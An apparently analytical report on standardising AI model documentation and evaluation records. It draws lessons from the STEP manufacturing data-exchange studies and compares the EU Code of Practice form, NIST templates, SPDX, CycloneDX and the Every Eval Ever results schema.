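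Brunnermeier and Martin checked their result by asking executives what percentage of development costs would disappear if data exchange worked perfectly, which gave a total of $1.02 billion. They treat the 3% difference between the two totals as evidence that the estimates are credible. But the close agreement looks like a coincidence, because the components differ widely. Suppliers' costs come to about $240 million when itemised, but almost $900 million using the executives' percentages. Tooling firms' costs come to $471 million when itemised, but only about $42 million if one applies the firms' average answer of 13% to the 1% of development spending that Brunnermeier and Martin assigned to them. The second method also leaves out the car makers' own costs, apart from delays.

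The order of magnitude still holds, and so does the finding that most of the money paid for people's time. An older survey of Michigan toolmakers, from 1991, suggests the same. They had to repair the design data in about half of their jobs and recreate it in another quarter. In about 15% of all cases, nobody noticed the errors until a machine had cut the tool.

### The 2002 estimate: savings from STEP

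The later study had a better sample. Gallaher and colleagues collected data from 66 firms that made cars, aircraft, ships or tooling. They did detailed case studies of six, and the other 60 came from a random selection of 100. The firms employed 13% of the workers in these industries, and Gallaher and colleagues scaled up the firms' answers by employment. Coverage was uneven. The shipbuilding suppliers in the sample had only 815 of an estimated 150,000 employees.

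They concluded that STEP could save these industries $928 million a year, and that in 2001 it was saving them $156 million, or 17% of that. The potential saving had two main sources.

- **$451 million from giving up the extra design systems that customers demanded.** Licences were a small part of the expense. Support staff cost $312 million, and designers were only about 70% as productive on a system they rarely used.
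- **$477 million from less work on each transfer.** Car and aircraft companies said that STEP saved about an hour at each end compared with IGES, and firms in the study's industries made some 2.8 million transfers through neutral formats in 2001. Shipbuilders reported 4 hours to prepare a large STEP file against 32 for IGES. Firms that used STEP also said it had cut manual re-entry by about 80%.

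The $451 million is mostly what firms would gain by escaping single systems imposed by their customers, and most of the $477 million is what they would gain by replacing an old neutral format with a better one. Neither amount compares a neutral format with bilateral translators, so someone choosing between a shared schema for AI records and a set of direct converters can't use the $928 million total as the difference. The study's ratings of the three arrangements don't supply that figure either, since they come from its introductory chapter and not from its survey.

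Gallaher and colleagues also calculated that STEP's benefits would be 11.4 times its costs. They assumed that STEP would reach 75% of its potential by 2010 and left out all development spending after 2001. Their year-by-year figures are more useful, and show that cumulative savings exceeded cumulative spending in 1998, 11 years after the first expenditure they could trace and about three years after STEP translators came on sale. Even these savings are partly guesswork, because they drew a standard adoption curve through one measured year.

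The two studies also differ on where the costs arise. The 1999 study found that the whole car industry spent $53 million a year on preventing problems. The 2002 study found $253 million of possible savings on prevention in the same industry, largely because it counted support staff and lost productivity. The 1999 study put the cost of delays at $90 million, but no firm in the 2002 study reported any, because they had all allowed for the expected problems in their schedules.

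### When bilateral translation is the better choice

The case for bilateral translation is strongest when few parties exchange few records, and at that scale it makes sense to translate by hand. If a developer releases four models a year and describes each one to three authorities, an employee has to fill in 12 forms. At three hours each, that takes 36 hours a year. Three direct translators, at two weeks apiece, would take about 240 hours to write, so they would need almost seven years to save the time spent on them. A common format would need even longer.

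One car maker, by contrast, estimated that it was involved in as many as 453,000 exchanges a year, and another said that the average exchange needed 4.9 hours of repair. Evaluation records look more like the car makers' exchanges, because a single model may have results on hundreds of benchmarks and many people want to compare them. Model documentation is closer to the 12 forms, so different kinds of record will probably have different answers.

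A pair of organisations can also settle questions of meaning, such as how each computes perplexity, in a phone call, and can include fields that nobody else uses. They can start now, and they need only each other's consent to start or to change what they agreed, whereas a committee took ten years to produce the first release of STEP.

Manufacturers mostly avoided neutral formats when they had the choice. Brunnermeier and Martin expected native files to remain the preferred form of exchange even as STEP spread. Three years later, companies told Gallaher and colleagues that they sent far more native files than neutral ones, and the three big American car makers had policies that in practice barred suppliers from sending neutral files.

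Some of their suppliers used STEP anyway. They designed a part in their own system, converted it through STEP into the customer's system and delivered a native file, so the customer never saw the neutral format. An AI developer could similarly keep its evaluation records in a shared schema and generate each authority's form from them, without waiting for any regulator to agree. It would still have to write one converter for each form, but could share those converters with other developers who use the same schema.

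Bilateral translators can be expensive even when exchanges are rare, because they go out of date between uses. American builders of ocean-going ships used to write their own direct converters, but these were out of date by the time the Navy awarded its next contracts, and writing new ones added significantly to the cost of each programme. Rare exchanges are cheap only if a person can do them by hand, which is realistic for a form but not for a warship design or 10,000 test transcripts. Bilateral translation also gets worse as more recipients join. With ten developers, a seventh recipient requires ten more translators, compared with one more post-processor under a common format.

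### Local mappings between peers

In *Schema Mediation in Peer Data Management Systems*, the database researchers Halevy, Ives and colleagues propose an arrangement that needs neither a translator for every pair nor a common schema. They object that ordinary data-sharing tools usually require a comprehensive schema before anyone can share anything, and that changing the schema later is laborious and may break what people have already built on it. For small jobs, people therefore turn to simpler tools that record little of what the data mean.

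In a peer data management system, each organisation is a peer that keeps its own schema and supplies mappings to a few others. *Schema Mediation for Large-Scale Semantic Data Sharing* describes this as replacing a single schema with an interlinked collection of mappings. *Data Management for Peer-to-Peer Computing* (Bernstein, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2002) proposed a formal model for databases linked this way.

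Suppose an outside evaluator of AI models has one table of test runs, which identifies each model by an internal code, and another that gives the public name for each code. A regulator has a single table of results with the columns `model`, `benchmark` and `score`. The mapping is a rule that wherever a run and a name have the same code, the regulator's table should contain that name with the run's benchmark and score. If an analyst at the regulator asks for all results on network intrusion, the software rewrites the request as a query on the evaluator's two tables, runs it there and returns the results under the regulator's column names.

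Software can also chain mappings. If the evaluator has a mapping to a developer's database, the software can rewrite the question a second time and fetch the developer's results too, even though the regulator and the developer have never agreed on a mapping. Tatarinov and Halevy, in *Efficient Query Reformulation in Peer Data Management Systems*, extend this to any peer that a path of mappings can reach, but warn that following every path is highly inefficient.

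In *HepToX*, a design for a network of this kind, each new peer maps its schema to those of only a few existing peers, called its acquaintances, as when one hospital matches its records to another's. Sixteen organisations need only 15 such links to form a connected network. Two-way translation over these links takes 30 programs, compared with 32 for a neutral format with two-way exchange and 240 for direct translation between all pairs. Judged only by the number of programs, the peer network does as well as the neutral format, and it needs no committee.

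Information can be lost when records pass through intermediary organisations. In the earlier example, the developer and the regulator had 30 fields in common, and a neutral format delivered 24 of them. If the records instead pass through an evaluator whose database holds only 18 of the 30, only those 18 arrive, even though the developer and the regulator can store them all. Longer chains lose more. If each conversion preserves 90% of the content, a chain of four preserves about 66%, while the two conversions that a neutral format always takes preserve 81%.

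*Managing Semantic Loss during Query Reformulation in Peer Data Management Systems* (2010) proposes an algorithm that tracks this loss by comparing successive versions of a question. In early tests, the algorithm improved both the number and the quality of the answers. But the researchers could not evaluate it fully because they had no existing peer systems to test it on. They used a small network of their own with artificial data instead. Bernstein and colleagues had set out the idea of such systems eight years earlier, so it had evidently not spread far outside research.

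Peers may also contradict one another, for example when the developer's and the evaluator's databases give different scores for the same model on the same test. *A Logic Framework for P2P Deductive Databases* (2019) compares several ways to handle inconsistent data. One earlier proposal treats the entire network as inconsistent if a single peer breaks its own rules, and another ignores that peer. In the paper's own basic framework, each peer's data takes priority over what other peers provide. That rule might suit a regulator, but the developer would apply it too, so the same question would get different answers depending on who asked.

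Few developers would let a regulator's software query their internal databases, so AI reporting is unlikely to adopt the full system. The way such networks grow may be more useful. If newcomers keep connecting to the same member, its format becomes a hub, and most records need only two conversions, as with a neutral format. Inspect's log format may be becoming such a hub, since Transluce and *Every Eval Ever* both provide converters from it. A hub like this takes almost no work to set up, but the format belongs to the UK AI Security Institute, which can change it to suit its own testing.

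## Putting model documentation into common fields

Most public descriptions of AI models are model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed in 2019. A model card has headings for the model's basic details, intended uses, test conditions and limitations. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, stores each card as a text file with a block of structured data at the top. Software can read a licence or a dataset name from that block, but the rest of the card is ordinary prose.

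### How completely developers fill in model cards

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that about two thirds of the models on Hugging Face have a card, and that half of these cards are shorter than about 240 words. Popular models are better documented. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 and found cards for 498. Of the 500 models, 85% had an explicit licence, 75% had safety-specific fields and 21% had an acceptable use policy.

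The 75% figure is probably too high, because Chae and colleagues identified safety content by keyword search. They note that many safety sections contain only general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing any test or observed failure. They also found that the amount of governance information in a card depended on who developed the model and was almost unrelated to its number of downloads.

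In a larger study, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an existing tool to convert the Hugging Face pages of 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads, into machine-readable inventories. They then counted how often each field was filled in.

| Field | Share of inventories that contain it |
|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
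| Description | 99.99% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Hyperparameters (training settings) | 25% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| Energy consumption | 0.02% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Evaluation metric | 0% |

Nearly every inventory had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions (0.22%) were more than placeholder text. A check for the field's presence would have passed almost every inventory.

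The zeros are hard to believe, because *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in more than 90 of the 100 cards it examined from the same site. The samples differ, but not enough to explain a drop from over 90% to zero. Most likely the developers had written the information down and the tool failed to find it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may have affected which fields appear. Their figures therefore reflect both what developers write and how much of it this tool can find.

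### The European Commission's form

Independent experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The code's Model Documentation Form has about three dozen items. Some cover the model's name and release dates, its architecture and size, the kinds of input and output it handles, its licence and its intended uses. Others cover training, including the data, computation and energy used.

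Many of these items are precise enough for a schema. A developer reports the energy used for training in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures, and selects the origins of the training data from six categories, such as web crawling and user data. But because the form is a Word document, each company that wants to store the answers in a database has to design its own fields.

Under the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a copy of that part of the Code, signatories must document at least all the information in the form, but completing the form itself is optional. Two signatories could therefore comply while using quite different layouts. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency duties.

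### NIST's templates

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a NIST draft, provides one template for datasets and another for models. The model template has eight top-level fields: identifying descriptors, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. Only the first is required. Developers may fill a field with free text, structured values, links, subfields or a mix of these.

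Two default profiles divide the top-level fields into dozens of subfields and label each as required, recommended or optional, sometimes depending on conditions. Even so, a developer that releases a model under a licence could conform to the default model profile by providing little more than the model's name, a short description, the licence and a version number for the document.

The draft is voluntary and meant for documents that developers publish, whereas much of the EU form is for authorities only. The draft covers a model's architecture and parameters but leaves out other parts of an AI system, such as a filter that screens the model's answers. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, objected to this limit in NIST's earlier outline. It argued that many of the most significant risks come from the way components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for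 Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. NIST kept the limit, saying that documentation of whole systems is less mature and that there is too little literature to standardise. A developer whose safety argument depends on a filter would therefore have to add its own field for the filter.

Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that organisations publish both human-readable and machine-readable documents. But so far the templates are tables in a PDF, and an annex with a machine-readable example is only "under consideration". The tables also contain errors that a schema would expose. In the default model profile, the description and the "Required" label for the document's version number are swapped. A person can see what was meant, but a program that built a schema from the table would get a field with the description "Required".

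### SPDX and CycloneDX

Software companies already exchange machine-readable inventories of the components in their products, so that a customer can check licences or find out which products contain a faulty library. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now also cover AI models and datasets. Both have published schemas, so programs can check files against them.

SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, introduced its AI and dataset profiles in version 3.0, which was at the draft stage of becoming an international standard in 2026 (ISO/IEC, *SPDX® Specification V3.0*, 2026). The project released a first candidate for version 3.1 in January 2026 (SPDX, 2026). Bennet's *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (2026) lists readiness for the EU AI Act among the reasons for collecting more information in the existing profiles.

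The SPDX AI profile has optional fields for information such as limitations, energy consumption and model type. For conformance, SPDX's *AI* requires only that each model have one declared licence, which comes from its author, and one concluded licence, which the person writing the inventory believes applies. A file with both would conform even if it contained nothing about how the model was trained.

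If a developer describes the training, SPDX has a single text field, *informationAboutTraining*, for describing the algorithms, techniques, evaluation metrics and training data. SPDX can also link a model to a separate entry for each dataset, which is much easier for software to use, but the profile does not require these links.

CycloneDX comes from the OWASP Foundation, a software security organisation, and is also an Ecma International standard. Its *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, explains how to describe a model in the format. The model is a component with a name, a version and, where possible, a package address that points to an exact copy in a public repository. A `pedigree` object lists the models it was derived from. A `modelCard` object contains its architecture, datasets, test results, intended users, use cases and limitations.

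The `modelCard` object is closer to the original model card than anything in SPDX, partly because its designers took most of its fields from a Google toolkit for making such cards. The guide's writers acknowledge that models and disclosure rules have changed a great deal since the object was designed, and they plan significant improvements.

Differences between SPDX and CycloneDX field names may explain some of the zeros that Erfan and colleagues found. Their checklist for CycloneDX files included `informationAboutTraining`, which is an SPDX name. It also included `intendedUse`, but CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* puts intended uses under `useCases`. A program that looks for one format's field names in the other format's files will report information as missing even when the files contain it.

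### Croissant and research vocabularies

Croissant is a format for describing datasets only, released in 2024 by MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium. Its files use a form of JSON and build on schema.org, the vocabulary that many websites use to describe their pages to search engines. A Croissant file records a dataset's name, licence and source, lists its files and describes how the records inside them are organised, so that a program can load the data as well as catalogue it. Hugging Face and other dataset sites generate these files automatically. A model's documentation could link to the Croissant file for each public dataset used in training, so the developer would not have to describe the dataset again. This helps less with private data, which may have no Croissant file to link to.

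Researchers have also proposed machine-readable forms for the AI Act itself. Several are ontologies, formal vocabularies that define kinds of things and how they relate. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) covers two of them, AIRO and VAIR, and connects them to an existing vocabulary for data privacy. *Developing an Ontology for AI Act Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (2025) covers a report that some organisations must write before they use a high-risk AI system. Staff mostly write these reports in word processors, and the ontology would let software store and process the contents.

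Other proposals resemble forms more than vocabularies. *TechOps* (2025) offers templates for the Act's technical documentation, and *AICat* (2025) proposes a way to catalogue AI systems. *PASTA* (2026) describes Compliance Cards, which record facts about a system so that a set of rules can be applied to predict whether it complies with the Act. The paper describes the field as fragmented, because different people document different stages of a system's life and most templates concentrate on technical capabilities rather than legal duties. It also introduces its own format, meant to work across several policies.

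These proposals could help regulators check documents automatically. For general-purpose models, though, the Commission's form already has official standing, so a schema for it would probably help exchange more than another vocabulary would.

### Five fields in three forms

The table lists five fields from the EU form and shows what a translator would find for each in NIST's default model profile and in CycloneDX version 1.7. "Exact" means the translator can copy the value unchanged, and "Conversion" means it has to change the value's structure or meaning.

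| Field | EU form | NIST default profile | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model identity | Model name, plus the public versions covered | Name: exact. Versions: conversion | Name: exact. Versions: conversion |
| Parent model | Earlier general-purpose models that this one modifies | Conversion, to a description of the model's lineage | Conversion, to a list of ancestors |
| Training data | Types, origins and total size, with descriptions | Conversion, to one document per dataset | Conversion, to a list of datasets |
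| Training compute | Number of operations, to two significant figures | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Intended use | Either intended or restricted uses, in about 200 words | Conversion, after someone reads the text | Conversion, after someone reads the text |

Only the model's name matches exactly between the EU form and CycloneDX. One EU form can cover several public versions of a model, but a CycloneDX component describes only one, so the translator would have to write a separate component for each version. CycloneDX identifies a version most precisely by its address in a public repository. Models that customers can use only through the developer's servers have no such address, and for these the European Commission accepts the service's web address as evidence of authenticity.

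The EU form and CycloneDX both have an entry for parent models, but the EU entry covers only general-purpose models already placed on the market. If a company fine-tuned its own unreleased model and sold the result, it would list the unreleased model as an ancestor in CycloneDX but write "N/A" on the EU form. A translator that turned "N/A" into an empty list of ancestors would make it look as if the company had trained the released model from scratch.

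NIST's description of lineage also covers distillation, in which developers train a new model on the outputs of an older one. This matters for safety because the new model may inherit the older model's way of refusing requests. According to Chae and colleagues, developers rarely disclose such influences in a standard way.

Training data documentation can be converted in one direction only, from separate dataset records to totals. Suppose a developer used three datasets and has a separate record for each, as in NIST's profile or CycloneDX: 12 trillion tokens from a web crawl, 2 trillion from licensed sources and 1 trillion of synthetic text. A program can add up the sizes, enter 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens on the EU form and tick three boxes for the origins. But nobody can work out from the completed form how much of the data was synthetic. A developer that has to supply both kinds of document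 should therefore keep the separate records and calculate the totals from them.

The most surprising gap is the lack of a field for training compute, which laws use to decide which models to regulate. Chae and colleagues give thresholds of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for the EU's stricter duties and 10<sup>26</sup> for California's law on frontier AI. A developer could mention the number in NIST's description of the training procedure, or put it in a CycloneDX extension field under a name of its own choosing, but the receiver's software would have no standard place to find it. CycloneDX has a place for energy use, but this can't substitute for compute because the same number of operations takes more energy on older chips.

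Intended use is the easiest field to get badly wrong. The EU form has a single box where a developer may list either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts. NIST's profile has separate subfields for intended tasks and out-of-scope uses, while CycloneDX has a list of use cases. If a developer wrote "surveillance, medical diagnosis" in the EU box to forbid those uses, a translator that copied the text into CycloneDX's `useCases` would list them as intended uses. The Commission could prevent this by adding a tick-box to show whether the listed uses are intended or restricted.

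### NIST's profiles and STEP's application protocols

NIST's profiles resemble STEP's application protocols, since each specifies what people must fill in for one purpose. A NIST profile can make optional fields compulsory, but not the reverse. It can also add fields and prescribe formats, such as the format of a release date. A developer that claims conformance must state whether it means conformance to the basic template or to a particular profile.

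A profile could therefore fill some of the gaps in the table. Amironesei and Dunietz say that one possible reason to write a profile is that a geographic area has its own policy requirements. An EU profile could add a required subfield for training compute under "Training", using the Commission's unit and precision. A developer could then produce one document that satisfied the template and contained that part of the EU form.

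STEP's protocols all draw on the same detailed definitions, whereas NIST's profiles share only the broad top-level fields. Suppose the EU profile has a subfield called "Training computation", measured in operations, and a group of hospitals writes a profile with "Compute budget", measured in hours of chip time. Both profiles conform, because the template only reserves "Training" for information about training. Software written for the EU profile could find the training section in the hospitals' document, but not the amount of computation.

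NIST's rules are also written in English, not in a formal language like EXPRESS, and a person has to judge whether some of them are met. For example, a field may not contain information irrelevant to its description.

NIST's profiles can specify what a developer must report, but unlike an application protocol, they don't ensure that two profiles record the same fact in the same way. One remedy would be to require every profile to use the applicable subfields from a shared list, which would fix each subfield's name, meaning and unit. The default profiles could become that list, but for now they are only a suggested starting point that other profiles may modify.

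One advantage of NIST's looser approach is that any interested party can write a profile, whereas STEP's protocols had to wait for a handful of specialists. A group of hospitals could have a usable profile within months. But if many groups write profiles without a shared list, they will need translators to convert documents from one profile to another.

### Fields that hold paragraphs

The EU form recommends lengths for 15 of its prose answers, totaling about 3,000 words. A translator can copy these answers from one text field to another without losing a word, but it can't check them against a rule, convert the units in them or compare them with another developer's answers. Tolerances in design files posed the same problem when they were written only as notes for people to read.

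The Commission's example answer for the training process describes two stages. In the first, the model makes one pass over a large body of text and learns to predict the next word. In the second, it makes ten passes over data about human preferences. Copying this answer into NIST's field for the training procedure is easy, since that field also accepts text. But if a regulator's database has separate columns for the stage, the kind of data and the number of passes, someone has to read the paragraph and pick out six values. If another developer leaves out the number of passes, software won't detect the omission, because the field still contains text.

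Generating prose from fields is much simpler than extracting fields from prose. A program that has the six values can insert them into a standard sentence and produce an acceptable paragraph. Developers would therefore do better to store facts in separate fields and generate the prose from them.

Fields with a fixed choice of answers can lose information too. CycloneDX has a field for the learning approach, with five permitted values. The guide's example lists Qwen-7B, a language model trained largely on web text, as "supervised", which means learning from labelled examples. By the guide's definitions, "self-supervised" would fit better, since such a model learns by predicting parts of a text from other parts. The file is valid with either value. No single value would be right for the two-stage process in the Commission's model answer.

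Some items should probably stay as prose. The EU form has a box for how and why the developer made its main design choices, and no list of options could cover the possible reasons. NIST's draft lets a machine-readable document keep free text under a broad label such as "intended use", so software can find the right paragraph for a person to read.

Language models can now do much of this reading. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) used a language model to write cards section by section from the material in a model's repository. When the researchers withheld the paper about the model, considerably more sections came out empty. That is a problem for most models on Hugging Face, because only 13.5% of the inventories Erfan and colleagues generated linked to a paper.

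A language model can also extract a wrong value that passes every check. For example, it might take "trained for 10 epochs" from a paragraph about the second stage and enter 10 for the whole training run. A translator that uses a language model should keep the original paragraph next to each extracted value and mark the value as machine-extracted, so that a reviewer can check it against the text.

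## Recording evaluation results so that others can compare them

Readers can compare two test scores only if they know how the testers obtained them, but most published scores come with little of that information. Every Eval Ever is the closest existing example of a neutral format for AI evidence. It consists of a JSON schema for evaluation records, converters into that schema, a validator and a public collection of results. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from universities, companies and non-profits, launched it in February 2026, and Batzner and colleagues described it in a paper that June.

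Every Eval Ever is a translation layer for programs that run tests, and does not run tests itself. About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on its schema, and about 110 commented less formally. The designers included a field only if an existing testing program or published result already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they expected other testers to be able to supply it.

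### The five blocks of a record

The hacking test from earlier, in which a model solved 12 of 40 exercises, might look like this in version 0.2.2 of the schema. The developer and model are invented.

```json
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "network_intrusion/example-model-1/1796119200",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1796119200",
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
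    "source_organization_name": "Example Lab",
    "evaluator_relationship": "first_party"
  },
  "eval_library": { "name": "inspect_ai", "version": "0.3.206" },
  "model_info": {
    "name": "example-model-1",
    "id": "example-lab/example-model-1",
    "inference_platform": "example-lab"
  },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "network intrusion set",
    "source_data": {
      "dataset_name": "network intrusion set",
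      "source_type": "other"
    },
    "metric_config": {
      "metric_name": "success rate",
      "lower_is_better": false,
      "score_type": "continuous",
      "min_score": 0,
      "max_score": 1
    },
    "score_details": { "score": 0.3 },
    "generation_config": {
      "generation_args": { "temperature": 1.0, "max_tokens": 8000 }
    }
  }],
  "detailed_evaluation_results": {
    "format": "jsonl",
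    "file_path": "example_samples.jsonl",
    "total_rows": 40
  }
}
```

Batzner and colleagues divide this information into five blocks.

- Source metadata identifies who reported the result. The value `evaluation_run` means that it comes from a test run, while `documentation` means that somebody copied it from a paper or leaderboard. `evaluator_relationship` separates developers who test their own models from outsiders.
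- Model information covers the model's name and how the tester reached it, either through a company's servers (`inference_platform`) or with software on the tester's own machines (`inference_engine`). The same model can give different answers on different servers.
- The generation configuration holds settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer.
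- Evaluation results contain each score and what it means. A score of 0.31 is good on a measure of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on most coding tests, so the record must include `lower_is_better`.
- Instance-level data, meaning the results for individual test items, go in a separate file.

The generation configuration and the item file are optional. The record above would still be valid if the developer deleted the temperature. Batzner and colleagues kept the list of required fields short so that they could include existing results with incomplete settings. This made a large collection possible, but a valid record may not contain enough information to compare its score with another record's.

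Some definitions are still unsettled. The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* from July 2026 lists 79 open comments on version 0.2.2. Contributors want a clearer definition of `evaluator_relationship`. If a website republishes a developer's own score, one contributor might enter `third_party` because the website is independent, and another `first_party` because the developer ran the test. According to another comment, the schema also has no flag for averages, so a mean over a suite of tests looks like a score on one benchmark.

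### A separate line for each test item

The item file for the hacking test would have 40 lines, one for each exercise. Each line has the input, the correct answer, the model's output, the score and the method the testing software used to find the answer in the output. It can also include the number of tokens used, the time taken and any error, such as a timeout. If the model uses tools in a test, the line contains the full sequence of messages and tool calls. The main record can include a checksum of the item file so that a recipient can detect any changes to the file.

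This file lets a reader check things that an average hides. Two models that each solve 12 of 40 exercises may have solved the same 12 or have no successes in common. Researchers can also estimate how hard each item is. Batzner and colleagues did so with a standard model from educational testing, in which the probability of a correct answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(θ − *b*)</sup>)

where θ is the ability of the AI model and *b* is the difficulty of the item. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%, and if ability is two units higher, it is 88%. They applied it to three datasets and concluded that word puzzles from Wordle Arena were generally harder than the science questions in GPQA Diamond, and varied more in difficulty. However, they fitted each dataset separately, with 46 AI models for the puzzles and 69 for the science questions, so the two difficulty scales may not be directly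 comparable.

### Converters and the validator

The project provides pre-processors for three widely used testing programs: Inspect, Stanford's HELM and EleutherAI's lm-eval-harness. None of them simply renames fields.

HELM saves each run in several files, and the converter needs four of them: the run's settings, the prompts and outputs, a description of the test, and the statistics for each item. A fifth file contains the average scores. If it is missing, the main record may contain no scores, even though the item scores exist.

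The lm-eval-harness program records whether higher scores are better, but the schema records whether lower scores are better, so the converter has to reverse this field. If an item has no numeric score, the converter gives it a 0 and marks the answer as wrong, so a receiver can't distinguish a question that the model failed from one that nobody scored. In a test of dangerous abilities, this would make the model look safer than it is.

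The Inspect converter preserves the most detail about an agent's setup, including its tools, its limits and its sandbox (the closed environment it worked in). If another AI model graded the answers, the converter can also keep that model's name and grading instructions. Contributors have added converters for more than a dozen other sources, mostly public leaderboards.

The validator checks that a record has the required fields, that values have the right type, that fields with a fixed list of options contain one of them, and that the parts of the record are consistent. Contributors can run it on their own machines before submitting. For the shared collection, it also checks that all the files are there and warns about likely duplicates but doesn't reject them.

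The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a post-processor that turns these records into the small files Hugging Face uses to show scores on its model pages. It transfers only four fields (dataset, task, score and date) and adds a link to the full record, where readers can find the temperature and other settings. Before publishing, the program looks for an existing score for the same model and task, and flags a conflict if the numbers differ. It supports four benchmarks so far.

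### What the collected results leave out

By May 2026 the collection had more than 200,000 results from 31 formats. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each format's results had particular fields filled in, then averaged across the formats.

| Field | Average share filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Web address or repository of the source | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
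| Inference platform | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum answer length | 23% |
| Number of model parameters | 3% |
| Model licence | 3% |

These averages give a small format as much weight as a large one. If one format had 99 results that omitted the platform and another had a single result that included it, the average across formats would be 50%, although only 1% of results included the platform. The actual collection is similarly lopsided, and the platform is missing or "unknown" in more than 98% of individual results.

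Temperature also looks worse by this count. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric from the same source and found no temperature recorded for 93.9% of them. In IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, the 2% given for the platform is a share of results, but the figure of less than 25% for temperature appears to be the average over formats. Placing the two side by side makes temperature seem much better documented than the platform.

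The gaps exist mainly because about 71% of the results came through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, and papers often report scores without the settings. The fill rates therefore mostly reflect how researchers publish scores. A developer that converted its own Inspect logs could fill in far more of the schema.

A converter can't restore settings that nobody wrote down, and repeating the tests would be expensive. Batzner and colleagues estimated that rerunning everything in the collection would cost about $221,000 with a mid-priced model and $368,000 with an expensive one. They assumed short questions and answers, so tests of agents would cost much more.

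The model name is the only field in the table that is always filled in, but its spelling is inconsistent. The collection's most frequently tested models include both "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 results, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604. Anyone who searched for one spelling would miss about half of these results.

### Equal labels, different meanings

HELM gave LLaMA 65B an MMLU score of 63.7, while lm-eval-harness gave it 48.8. Every Eval Ever, a common format for evaluation results, stores these conflicting scores in separate records and names the program that produced each one in the `eval_library` field. Because this field differs, the validator doesn't treat the records as duplicates. If someone submits a third score without naming the program, the validator accepts the record but issues a warning, and an analyst can later exclude it.

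The `eval_library` field makes the likely source of the gap visible at once. According to IBM Research, Hugging Face researchers needed a lengthy investigation to find it when the scores first appeared. However, the field doesn't explain why the two programs' scores differ by 15 points. The converters suggest one possible reason. For multiple-choice questions, the lm-eval-harness converter takes the option that the model rates as most probable, while the HELM converter checks whether the model's written answer matches the correct one. A model that rates option B highest but writes a sentence instead of "B" could pass under the first method and fail under the second. A regulator would do best to compare only scores from the same program, and preferably the same version of it.

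Perplexity per token and perplexity per word are harder to keep apart because both can have the same label. The lm-eval-harness converter keeps the program's own metric names, so `word_perplexity` and `byte_perplexity` (a third variant, measured per byte) stay separate. People who contributed token-based scores by hand gave them a name that identifies them as token-based. Telling the variants apart depends on these names, though, and a record labeled only "perplexity" could still be valid.

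With two more numbers, a receiver could convert one score into the other. Suppose the text has *T* tokens and *W* words. Since both scores come from the same total error,

word perplexity = (token perplexity)<sup>*T* / *W*</sup>

For Llama-2-7B, the published scores of 5.47 and 8.79 imply about 1.28 tokens per word. For OPT-6.7B, 10.86 and 12.29 imply about 1.05. The ratios differ because the models split text into tokens differently. Every Eval Ever has no dedicated fields for token and word counts, but contributors could put them among the metric's parameters. This small addition would make thousands of otherwise incompatible scores usable.

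### Rerunning fourteen HELM benchmarks

Batzner and colleagues also tested whether the format could help explain why a repeated test gives a different result. They reran fourteen HELM benchmarks on their own machines, using three open models with about seven billion parameters each (Pythia, Vicuna and Falcon). They converted HELM's published results and their own into Every Eval Ever and compared the scores item by item.

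They matched the items using a hash, a short code computed from each item's exact prompt and first correct answer. Items with the same content have the same hash, whatever their position in the file. This matching worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

All three failures involved Entity-Matching, in which a model decides whether two product descriptions refer to the same item. Both runs had 1,000 examples, numbered identically, but no hashes in common. Newer versions of a software library that HELM used to prepare the data put the rows in a different order, so the same random selection picked different products. Anyone who matched the examples by number would have unknowingly compared answers to different questions.

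On a reasoning benchmark, Pythia's published answers were all empty and scored zero, whereas the new run produced text and some correct answers. HELM's more detailed files showed that the model had produced text in the original run too. Each answer began with a line break, which HELM treated as the signal to stop, and so left the answer empty. The original run also used an outside company's servers, while the new one used local software. The common records showed the empty answers, but the researchers needed HELM's files and source code to find out why they were empty.

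WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, gave the same score in about 92% of comparisons for all three models. This is roughly what one would expect from chance, because the benchmark uses a high temperature and the answers vary between runs. If a model has probability *p* of getting an item right in any one run, two independent runs agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *p*<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>

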